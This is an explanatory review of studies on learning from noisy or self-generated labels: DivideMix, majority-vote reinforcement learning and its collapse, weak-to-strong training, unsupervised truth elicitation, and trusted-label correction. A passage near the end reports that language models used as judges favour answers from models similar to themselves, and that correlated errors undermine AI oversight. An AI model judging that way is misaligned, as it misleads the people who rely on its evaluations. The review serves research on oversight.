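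How well the remedies worked depended on the settings and the type of network. With 500 labels, requiring 64 labelled pictures per batch instead of 16 raised the error to 19.4%. A different type of network had an error of 29.5% even with both remedies, because it fitted the wrong pseudo-labels without properly learning the correct labels. Adding dropout and random colour changes reduced its error to 10.9%.

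The second remedy also depends on the labelled pictures having correct labels. If labeller B had labelled them, showing them to the network more often would only have reinforced the "cheap" rule.

### Wrong corrections in DivideMix

DivideMix discards suspicious labels to limit the damage they do, but it must then replace them with its own predictions. In *Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2021) tracked each picture after redrawing 90% of the CIFAR-10 labels at random, which left about 81% of all labels wrong.

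DivideMix rarely accepted a wrong label, as its designers intended. But throughout training, a large share of its predictions matched neither the given label nor the true class. The given labels were wrong at random, so they contained no pattern that could have taught the networks these mistakes. The networks produced these wrong predictions themselves, and the next round of training used them as labels.

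DivideMix's best accuracy was 76.0%, compared with 92.8% for a method that Chen and colleagues designed to reduce the problem. Like DivideMix, this method trains two networks that check each other's labels, but it never discards a label completely. Every picture gets a blend of its given label and the networks' prediction, weighted by the estimated chance that the given label is right.

When Chen and colleagues rounded those weights, so that each picture had either its given label or the predicted one, accuracy peaked at 73.8% and fell to 23.9% by the end of training. In some rounds, the procedure classed more than 95% of the labels as probably correct, and this error carried over into later rounds. Chen and colleagues think further tuning could have stabilised the training. When 80% or fewer of the labels were redrawn, rounding the weights made almost no difference.

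The new method's 17-point advantage over DivideMix is limited evidence about confirmation bias, because the new method also used much stronger distortions of the training pictures, and a rival with the same distortions scored 89.6%. With half of the labels redrawn, the new method was only 1.2 points ahead of DivideMix. Accumulating errors were therefore a serious problem for DivideMix mainly when very few correct labels remained to counteract them.

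### A second round of weak-to-strong training

In weak-to-strong training, a student is often more accurate than the labels it learned from, but using it to relabel the data for another round of training can still reduce accuracy. Zhou, Shen and Cheng (2025), in *Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-Capabilities*, tested this on language models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, using eight tasks ranging from arithmetic to common sense. The first student got more answers right than its weak supervisor, but a second student, trained on the first one's answers, got fewer right than the first.

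The second student thus learned less from the better labels. Mixing both sets of labels gave results in between. Zhou and colleagues blame overconfidence and a lack of variety in the strong model's answers. The earlier results on learnable errors suggest a related reason: some of the weak model's errors are hard for a stronger model to copy, so they tend to average out. A strong model's own errors are by definition ones that a similar model can make, so little in a second round of training counteracts them.

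### Rewarding the majority answer

Reinforcement learning on a model's own majority answers makes self-training almost continuous, because the labels change whenever the model does.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for a single question, if training keeps increasing the expected value of this reward, the probability of the model's most likely answer converges to 1, whether or not that answer is right. This is another case of completion. A model that gives a wrong answer 40% of the time and the right one 35% of the time will probably end up always giving the wrong one if nothing corrects it. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same cycle, in which a false but popular answer earns rewards and its share of the vote grows.

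Two things can interrupt the cycle. First, votes depend on chance. If the model's remaining answers are scattered, the right answer in this example would still win about three in ten votes of 64 samples each. Second, and more importantly, a model trains on many questions at once. What it learns from the others can change its most common answer to this one, and the mistakes on different questions may cancel within a batch, as Wilson and colleagues found. The proposition describes the effect of the reward on one question, so it cannot predict the result of training on thousands.

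The gains can be large. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, applied the method to the test questions themselves, without using their answers. For each question, the model wrote 64 solutions to determine the majority answer and trained on 32 of them. The table gives the average accuracy of a single answer before and after training. The first three tests cover mathematics, and GPQA covers graduate-level science.

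| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2% | 35.6 → 68.1% | 46.7 → 83.4% | 29.1 → 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0% | 32.6 → 59.3% | 55.8 → 83.2% | 33.2 → 37.7% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0% | 23.3 → 32.3% | 48.6 → 63.7% | 30.8 → 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7% | 57.8 → 69.1% | 82.3 → 89.3% | 48.1 → 53.0% |

Older methods trained a model on its initial majority answers, so the accuracy of those answers limited how much it could improve. Zuo and colleagues' models exceeded that limit because the majority answers improved along with the model. In one run on the AMC questions, accuracy rose together for single answers and for the majority among 16. Models trained on one test also did better on the others, so they had done more than settle on answers to particular questions.

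These figures probably overstate what the models learned from the votes. Several of the starting models had not been trained to follow instructions, and some of their early failures may have come from how they presented their answers. When Zhang and colleagues applied the same reward to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had that training, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose only from 76.4% to 78.2%. The gain could also have been smaller because they trained on separate questions, not the test questions. Training on the correct answers also produced 78.2%.

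### Collapse to a single answer

Longer training can undo the gains. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B for matching the majority of its own 32 answers. They used three sets of mathematics problems for training and measured accuracy on other problems. Early in training, the model improved about as fast as one that learned from correct answers, and its accuracy peaked at roughly twice its starting level. With two of the training sets, its peak matched that of the model that learned from correct answers.

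On the third and largest set, with 17,398 competition problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. The peak was 75% of the level that training on correct answers eventually reached. Accuracy also collapsed on one of the smaller sets when training continued for more than two passes through the data.

The reward shot up as the accuracy fell. The model had started writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. Because its answers all agreed, they earned the full reward. Shafayat and colleagues point out that a constant answer is one of the best possible strategies under this reward, and that we should expect training to produce it when it is easier to learn than mathematics.

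A model can learn to give the same answer to all 17,398 questions by picking up a single habit, whereas becoming certain of a different answer to each would require learning something about every question. Once that shared answer wins the vote on a few questions, the reward makes it more likely on the rest. The resulting errors all push the model toward the same answer, so larger batches would not cancel them.

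Other experiments confirm the collapse but show that it depends on the model and the subject. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models on 1,024 problems. Majority voting produced lasting improvements only in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra mathematical training and improved in both mathematics and science. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science problems for a while, then collapsed to a single output after about 500 steps. The other combinations of model and subject failed.

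They also tested a reward called self-certainty, which depends on how concentrated the model's own probabilities are and involves no vote. It led to collapse in every setting. This reward can rise without separate attempts reaching the same answer, whereas a vote at least requires that agreement, which mistakes often prevent.

Another experiment by Rahman and colleagues helps separate the effect of wrong labels from the effect of labels that change during training. For a chosen share of 2,048 problems, they replaced the correct answer with the model's own most frequent wrong answer, then kept the labels fixed. In mathematics and science, Qwen models still improved with up to 70% of the answers replaced. Llama models, and Qwen models on graph problems, got worse results once half were wrong. For the Qwen models, then, a high rate of their own common mistakes in the labels was less harmful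 than a reward they could raise by changing their answers. With fixed labels, a model that gives the same answer to every problem gets almost no reward.

### More confidence without more knowledge

A model can become more confident without a reward. Sumit and colleagues studied a simple form of self-training in Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. In each round, the model answered 3,000 trivia questions, trained on its own answers for two passes, then answered the questions again. The researchers tested the original model and its five successors on 600 multiple-choice questions from outside the trivia set.

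The original model was badly overconfident, with an average confidence of 96% and an accuracy of 57%. The researchers therefore first corrected its confidence by temperature scaling, using the correct answers to half of the questions, and kept that correction fixed while they measured later models on the other half. After five rounds, they found:

| Measure | Original model | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
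| Accuracy | 57.3% | 56.7% |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 71.1% | 70.4% |
| Accuracy on the fifth of questions with the highest confidence | 86.7% | 80.0% |

The first two changes are within the margin of error. With the original correction, however, average confidence was now 4.9 percentage points above accuracy, and the model's most confident answers, which a confidence threshold would keep, had become less reliable.

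According to the zero-average argument, training on sampled answers should not have this effect. Sumit and colleagues traced the effect to two details of the procedure. The model trained on each answer twice, and by the second pass the answer was no longer a fresh sample from the current model. Generation also excluded the least likely words, so if one word had a probability of 95% or more, the model always chose it, which is rounding on a small scale. This happened at 73% of the words in the first round and at 90% after five rounds, because a more confident model reaches the 95% threshold more often.

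The uncertainty in the model's answers fell by 60% over the first four rounds of retraining. When the researchers removed both details, the uncertainty stayed flat, as expected from the argument, though they ran that version only once. In another single run, training on only the most confident half of the answers made the model more overconfident than training on a random half.

Most of the excess confidence was easy to remove. The researchers rescaled each new model so that its average uncertainty matched that of the corrected original, which required no further labels. This worked almost as well as fitting the correction to the right answers. But rescaling cannot correct wrong answers, and the original correction did need labels.

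In this study, errors mostly persisted, with little sign that they spread to other questions. The test questions did not overlap with the trivia questions, so the study cannot show whether the model completed its errors on the trivia questions. Five rounds with one small model are also weak evidence of what would happen over fifty rounds with a larger one.

### When the gains last

The results so far suggest that gains last longest when the model is already good at the subject. Rahman and colleagues tested this with Llama3.2-3B, which had failed to learn from majority votes. After they trained it on 43,500 worked solutions to mathematics problems, all with correct final answers, the same kind of voting improved it. Training on the final solutions without the reasoning behind them did not help. The improvement was largest when the model had also been trained on 52 billion tokens of mathematical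 text beforehand.

So the model needed a good deal of outside information before it could learn from itself. The choice of problems also supplied some, because Rahman and colleagues kept only problems that a model solved between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts, and that selection requires the correct answers. Results on unselected problems might well be worse.

The length of training matters as much as the starting point. Shafayat and colleagues kept the peak performance by using a small set of correctly labelled problems to decide when to stop. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) also reports early success followed by collapse when rewards come from the model itself. It finds that small training sets prevent the collapse, and it describes training on the test questions, which Zuo and colleagues did, as a safe use of the method.

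This seems to conflict with Wilson and colleagues' expectation that repeating the same questions will let errors build up, but both may be right. Once all the answers to a question agree, that question has almost no further effect on training. With only a few questions, a model can reach agreement on each one before a single answer takes over. It would then avoid the collapse but keep any wrong answers that had won the vote.

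Voting across rephrased versions of each question can also help. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that the accuracy of majority answers fell sharply during training in three Qwen models, but remained stable when the votes included rephrased questions. A wrong answer that depends on a question's wording is less likely to win such a vote, though a misconception that survives rephrasing, or a constant answer to every question, could still win.

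None of this gives a reliable rule for deciding in advance. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the field has lacked a formal account of when such labels can be trusted, and Wilson and colleagues also call the question unsettled. A collapse at least gives some warning. In the experiments by Shafayat and colleagues, the reward and the model's distance from its original behaviour both jumped as accuracy fell, and monitoring them doesn't require correct answers. A model that settled on a different wrong answer to each question might show no such jump.

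## What can correct the errors, and what unlabelled data cannot show

Suppose labeller B is right. Perhaps the shop wanted to know which reviews would put other shoppers off, not which customers were pleased, and "cheap" does put shoppers off. All 10,000 labels are then correct. The reviews and labels are the same as before, so a training method would produce the same classifier whether B is right or wrong. If that classifier calls k of the 1,000 disputed reviews negative, it makes k mistakes if B is wrong and 1,000 − k if B is right, so it makes at least 500 mistakes in one of the two cases.

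More data from B, further rounds of self-training and recalibration to B's labels would not help, because they would also give the same results in both cases. Ignoring the noise is nearly optimal for the same reason. Correcting B's errors requires information from outside the reviews and B's labels.

### Two worlds with the same unlabelled data

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, asked what unlabelled data can show about which of several weak supervisors a student should trust. In their setting, labels are numbers and the error is the average squared difference from the true value.

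The main example uses three independent coin flips, u, z and v, each equal to 1 or −1. The student can use u and z but not v. One supervisor labels each case 2u + z + v, and the other labels it −2u + z − v. The true value is ½u + v in the first world and −½u − v in the second.

To the student, v is random noise that averages out. It therefore learns 2u + z from supervisor 1 and −2u + z from supervisor 2. The inputs, the supervisors' labels and the trained students are identical in the two worlds, but the right decisions are opposite:

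| | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
| Error of supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Error of a student trained on supervisor 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Best weights for supervisors 1 and 2 | 5/8 and 3/8 | 3/8 and 5/8 |

Training on supervisor 1's labels hurts in the first world and helps in the second. Without trusted labels, any rule for deciding whether to train will be wrong at least half the time in one of the worlds. The safest choice of weights is one half each, which adds 0.25 to the lowest possible error in each world. Comparing the supervisors doesn't help, because their disagreements show only how their errors differ, and any error they share cancels out.

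The missing information is small, however. To choose the weights, one only needs the average product of the true value and u, which is ½ in the first world and −½ in the second. Trusted labels provide an estimate of it. In general, with n trusted labels, Li and Cai prove that the expected extra error from choosing imperfect weights is at most

v₀² d / n.

Here v₀² is a bound on the average squared size of the trusted labels at any input, and d is the number of separate quantities to estimate. With m supervisors, d is at most m − 1, however many features the student has. In the example, d is 1 and, if the trusted labels are exact, v₀² is 2.25, so ten labels bring the expected extra error below 0.23. A matching lower bound shows that no method can do better by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

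These results assume squared error and a single linear student. Under those assumptions, training on a blend of two label sets gives the same blend of the students trained on each set separately. This doesn't generally hold when fine-tuning a whole neural network. All the experiments were also simulations. The bound concerns only the choice between existing supervisors, and repairing B's labels when B is the only supervisor is a harder problem.

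The trusted labels must also include inputs affected by the errors. Li and Cai show that a random sample may miss rare groups. B's errors affect one review in ten, so 40 random trusted labels would miss them all only about 1.5% of the time. If an error affected one review in a thousand, 1,000 random labels would miss it 37% of the time.

### Language models without trusted labels

The coin-flip example shows that a method can settle on the wrong pattern, but not whether real models do so. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested this with Llama 3.1, a family of language models. They wanted each model to separate true statements from false ones without any trusted labels for the task.

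Some of their methods used no labels. Contrast-consistent search makes two versions of a question about a statement, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No", and looks for a direction in the model's internal activations along which the two receive confident, opposite scores. Bootstrapped prompting, a form of self-training, shows the model examples with the labels it gave them in the previous round. Other methods learned from correct labels for a much easier task, comparing the sizes of numbers, in the hope that the result would carry over to the harder one.

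In the first test, the model had to tell right from wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. For each problem, the researchers picked one of two solutions at random and gave it an extra feature unrelated to its correctness. When the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with the chosen solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most lost less than 5 points with extra punctuation and less than 2 with a change of tense. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the methods find whichever feature is most salient to the model, and that agreement is more salient than tense.

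Farquhar, Varma and colleagues found the same weakness in 2023, in *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*. They showed that contrast-consistent search may sort statements by whether a character in the prompt agrees with them or whether extra words are present. The 2026 tests cover more methods and use more realistic features.

The most realistic test used LIAR, a collection of statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Each statement has one label for factual correctness and another, unrelated one for political leaning. When the prompt was about political leaning, every method's answers matched the political labels better than the factual ones. This was still true of all but one group of methods when the prompt was about factual correctness.

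Even these results are slightly inflated. Contrast-consistent search finds a direction but can't determine which end of it means "true", so the researchers chose the end that better matched the correct labels. In practice, someone would have to say which end means "true", much as someone would have to say which of the two worlds is real.

The methods were also confident about questions with no factual answer, so high confidence was not a reliable sign that a question had one. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political value judgements and measured how much of the variation in scores came from the mathematics. The value judgements should have received scores near the middle of the scale. Equal confidence on both kinds of statement would give 50%. No method reached 60%, including some that were good at separating right solutions from wrong ones.

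The researchers tried two ways of reducing these problems. They combined up to 256 scoring directions into ensembles, weighting each direction by how well it agreed with the others or how well it did on the easy labelled task. They also trained a single direction on the easy labels and the unlabelled statements together. Both methods sometimes helped, but neither worked reliably across the tests. Only the ensembles' answers on LIAR matched the factual labels better when the prompt asked for facts. Agreement among many directions does not prevent errors if most of them follow the same salient feature, and several rules may fit the labels for number comparisons but give different answers on political statements.

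Canavan and colleagues did not test fine-tuning or the confidence loss from weak-to-strong training, so those might do better. They also warn that such failures would go unnoticed in practice, since people use these methods when they have no correct labels to check against.

### Trusted labels in every round

The most direct remedy is to have reliable people label a small part of the data. Lin, Liu and Zhou (2026), in *Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels*, use such a set to keep self-training from drifting. Their method needs to learn how wrong labels relate to right ones, but the trusted images have only correct labels. It therefore predicts which noisy labels those images would have received:

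1. Train one network with two outputs. One learns the current corrected labels, which at first are just the noisy ones, and the other learns to predict the original noisy labels.
2. Use the second output to simulate a noisy label for every trusted image.
3. Train a small correction network on most of the trusted images. It receives the simulated noisy label and the main network's internal features for an image, and it predicts the true label.
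4. Apply the correction network to the noisy data. Average its new labels with the original labels and all earlier corrections, using the weights that work best on the remaining trusted images.
5. Retrain on the averaged labels and repeat.

For labeller B, the correction network could learn that a negative label is unreliable when a review contains "cheap" and the customer sounds pleased. It can learn this only because the trusted data includes such reviews and the features capture both the word and the customer's opinion.

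The averaging limits the damage from a bad round. With the best possible weights, the averaged labels are at least as good as the original labels or any single round's corrections. In practice, the method has to estimate the weights from a few trusted images, so the guarantee is only approximate.

The table shows final test accuracy under artificial feature-dependent noise:

| Wrong labels | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, 5,000 trusted labels | CIFAR-100, standard | CIFAR-100, 5,000 trusted labels | CIFAR-100, 1,000 trusted labels |
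|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 78.2% | 92.7% | 60.0% | 70.6% | 66.3% |
| 40% | 54.5% | 91.1% | 40.1% | 63.6% | 55.4% |
| 60% | 39.7% | 85.2% | 20.9% | 55.0% | 46.5% |

With the correction, feature-dependent errors were no harder to overcome than random ones. At 60% noise on CIFAR-10, standard training scored 59.9% under uniform noise and 39.7% under feature-dependent noise. The corrected scores were 84.6% and 85.2%. This is probably because a predictable error is also easier to undo once it can be identified from trusted labels.

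But it isn't clear how much the noisy labels contributed. FixMatch misclassified only 4.2% of the CIFAR-10 test images using 4,000 correct labels and no labels for the other training images, which is better than any figure in the table. The networks and training differed, so the comparison is only rough. Still, someone with 5,000 trusted labels for ten easy classes might be wise to discard the noisy labels.

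On Clothing1M, where the label errors are real, the method reached 80.2% accuracy, or 78.2% with a tenth of the available trusted labels. DivideMix and progressive label correction, which used no trusted labels, scored between 74% and 75%. Several other methods that used trusted labels also came close to 80%, so the trusted labels probably account for much of the gain.

The correction is weaker when trusted labels are scarce. With 1,000 trusted labels on CIFAR-100, each class has ten, too few to represent every kind of mistake within a class. Accuracy was four to nine points lower than with 5,000. Averaging the corrections helped more with fewer trusted labels. At a noise rate of 60%, it added five points with 1,000 trusted labels and nothing with 5,000.

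The remedy fails entirely if the trusted labels contain the same error. A second annotator who also reads "cheap" as a complaint would confirm all of B's mistakes. It may be hard to find anyone whose labels can be trusted in the case that worries Yudkowsky and Christiano, where people judge a system that knows more than they do.

### A second view of the data

Other information about the same items can sometimes replace trusted labels. Avrim Blum and Tom Mitchell introduced *co-training* in 1998 for data with two separate sets of features, or views. A web page, for example, has its own text and the text of the links to it. Co-training fits one classifier to each view using a few labelled examples. Each classifier then labels the items it is most confident about, and those labels become training data for both.

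Co-training assumes that either view is enough to determine the class. It also assumes that the views are *conditionally independent*, so that once the class is known, one view carries no information about the other. Suppose the label errors depend only on the first view, x₁. Given the true class, the second view x₂ reveals nothing about x₁, and therefore nothing about whether the label is wrong:

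P(Y' | Y, x₂) = P(Y' | Y).

For a model that sees only x₂, feature-dependent noise becomes class-dependent noise, which averages out if the true label is still the most common one in each class.

For the product reviews, the second view could be the number of stars each customer gave. Suppose the stars always reveal whether a customer was pleased, and pleased customers are equally likely to write "cheap" whatever their rating. Labeller B then marks 20% of the pleased customers' reviews negative at every rating. A model that uses only the stars predicts that all the pleased customers' reviews are positive, with confidence 0.8, which corrects all 1,000 errors. A fixed threshold of 0.95 would reject these corrections, but a rule that takes the most confident predictions in each class would accept them.

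Independence can easily fail. Pleased customers who write "cheap" may tend to give four stars instead of five. If 900 of 1,600 four-star reviews contain the word, B marks 56% of them negative. The second model then learns that four stars mean an unhappy customer, and each classifier confirms the other's mistake. Unlabelled data can't show directly whether independence holds, because the condition concerns how the views are related within each true class.

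Co-teaching has a similar name but lacks this protection, because its two networks look at the same features.

### Models with different errors

A second model can also supply missing information, provided that it makes different mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure of how alike two language models are:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

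Observed agreement is the probability that the models give the same answer, averaged over questions. Expected agreement is what this probability would be for two unrelated models of the same accuracy. We subtract it from observed agreement because two very accurate models would agree most of the time even if they were unrelated. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated ones would, and a κ of 1 means they always agree.

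Goel and colleagues repeated weak-to-strong training with 12 pairs of open models on 15 language tasks. Students gained more when their supervisors were less similar to them, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity (κ) and gain. Much of this correlation reflects differences in accuracy, since a student can improve more when its supervisor is far more accurate. Adjusting for the accuracy gap weakened the correlation to −0.35, which is statistically significant but modest.

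To see what the students had learned, the researchers trained the same strong models on correct labels for comparison. The students were right on 72% of the questions that the supervisor got wrong and the comparison model got right. They were also right on 42% of the questions that the supervisor got right and the comparison model got wrong, so they had picked up some knowledge that correct labels alone had not brought out.

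When two labellers make different errors, their disagreements show that one of them is wrong but don't show which one. Suppose B mislabels 1,000 favourable "cheap" reviews and a second labeller disagrees with B on exactly those reviews. The disagreement would look the same if B were right and the second labeller were wrong. Adding more labellers helps only under further assumptions. Li and Cai consider three or more supervisors whose errors are unrelated to what a student would learn from the others. Even then, choosing between the supervisors requires one more number that only trusted labels can provide.

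Unrelated errors may also be getting harder to find. Among 130 language models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. All nine models they tested as judges of other models' answers favoured models similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, one Qwen judge accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from a Llama model, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, 51% to 41%.

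These findings are correlations. Showing that similarity causes the smaller gains would require making a model less similar without making it less capable, which Goel and colleagues say remains an open problem.

### A known confidence for each label

Sometimes a labeller knows which labels are doubtful. For example, a radiologist might mark a diagnosis as 60% certain. *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* assumes that every label comes with such a score. These scores make it possible to approximate the chance of each kind of error for each input.

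Training then uses a *forward correction*. The model predicts the true class, the error rates convert this prediction into probabilities for the noisy label, and the loss compares them with the label in the data. The correction is well known for class-dependent noise, and the paper extends it to error rates that vary by input.

This can correct labeller C's errors. At q = 0.6, an ordinary learner follows the wrong majority label on the favourable "cheap" reviews. Suppose instead that the learner is given C's error rates for reviews of this kind, which are 60% for positive reviews and zero for negative ones. If it assigns these reviews a probability p of being positive, the predicted share labelled "positive" is 0.4p. The actual share is 0.4, so the loss is smallest at p = 1, and the learner classifies all these reviews correctly even though most of their labels are wrong.

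For labeller B, q is 1, so the labels of "cheap" reviews carry no information, and the correction makes the learner ignore them. A model that uses the meaning of reviews could still classify these reviews correctly from what it learned elsewhere, but one that only counts words would have no information about what "cheap" means.

This works only if the scores are informative. The paper reports useful results with both artificial and real label noise, but a labeller who is unaware of a mistake will give the wrong label a high score. B would be certain about every "cheap" review. Replacing the missing scores with the confidence of a model trained on B's labels would add nothing, for the same reasons that confidence thresholds fail.

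### Recent benchmarks

Two recent benchmarks show how methods without trusted labels cope with errors that depend on the input. In June 2026, Islam and colleagues compared standard training, Co-teaching and DivideMix on their degraded CIFAR-10 pictures. They also used an older benchmark in which imperfect classifiers label undamaged pictures. With up to about 20% of labels wrong, the choice of benchmark made little difference. At higher noise rates, it mattered a good deal. In the following table, every method trained on the undamaged pictures:

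| Source of the wrong labels | Wrong labels | Standard | Co-teaching | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect classifiers | 47.8% | 63.3% | 65.8% | 57.8% |
| Low contrast | 47.3% | 59.1% | 42.8% | 45.2% |
| Random pixel noise | 49.2% | 60.6% | 44.9% | 45.8% |
| Coarse pixels | 58.2% | 46.5% | 27.1% | 37.0% |
| Blur, as if through glass | 64.6% | 41.2% | 21.4% | 29.9% |

At almost the same noise rate, Co-teaching went from slightly better than standard training to about 16 points worse. Islam and colleagues attribute this drop to *attractor classes*, which collect wrong labels from many true classes. Pixel noise made many things look like frogs, so the share of pictures labelled "frog" rose by 22 percentage points, and only 24% of the pictures with that label showed frogs. A network soon learns to predict such a common label, so the wrong labels have small losses and Co-teaching keeps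 them.

The researchers also suggest that wrong labels are easy to learn because they match the damaged pictures. This can't be the whole explanation, since under pixel noise Co-teaching did as badly with undamaged pictures as with damaged ones. The results for DivideMix are less convincing because it seems to have been poorly tuned for this test. With only 11% of labels wrong on the older benchmark, it scored 69%, which is far below its usual performance and below the 84% that standard training scored.

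In December 2025, Ma and colleagues compared ten methods on seven medical datasets, three of which contain real label errors. One of the three has retinal photographs labelled by community health workers, with an expert consensus for comparison, and another has chest X-rays with labels extracted from radiologists' reports. The table shows average accuracy over the last five passes through the data. Symmetric cross-entropy is a loss function that reduces the influence of labels to which the model assigns very low probability. DISC, like DivideMix, selects examples and relabels others.

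| Method | Retinal photographs (DRTiD) | Retinal photographs (Kaggle DR+) | Chest X-rays (CheXpert) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 46.4% | 65.6% | 37.1% |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 56.0% | 65.9% | 40.5% |
| Co-teaching | 38.3% | 62.4% | 35.3% |
| DivideMix | 41.1% | 54.0% | 21.2% |
| DISC | 45.2% | 54.0% | 31.4% |
| DISC, modified | 57.2% | 68.5% | 40.7% |

Six of the ten original methods did worse than standard training on DRTiD, and eight did worse on each of the other two datasets. Yet with artificial errors in half the labels of a balanced set of tissue images, Co-teaching scored 87% and DivideMix 82%, compared with 57% for standard training. Success on artificial noise was therefore a poor guide to success on real noise. One likely reason is that the artificial errors hardly depended on the image.

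Another reason is that some diseases are rare. On images of skin lesions with 20% artificial errors, Co-teaching soon discarded every correctly labelled example of two rare classes and then never recognised either class. There were too few of these examples for the network to learn them early, so their losses were larger than those of most wrong labels. The modified version of DISC, which uses a separate confidence threshold for each class and two changes to the loss, had the best final accuracy on all three datasets with real errors.

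Stopping training at the right time helped as much as many of the special methods. On DRTiD, Ma and colleagues stopped standard training at the point of highest accuracy on a separate set of noisy labels, and the model reached 59.4% accuracy. This was 13 points better than training to the end and two points below the best accuracy reached at any time. On the chest X-rays, the same procedure gave 34.3%, worse than training to the end. Noisy labels can sometimes replace trusted ones for deciding when to stop, but checking whether they have worked requires correct labels. Ma and colleagues point out that few medical datasets have both real errors and reliable corrections, which makes it hard to establish why the methods fail on real noise.
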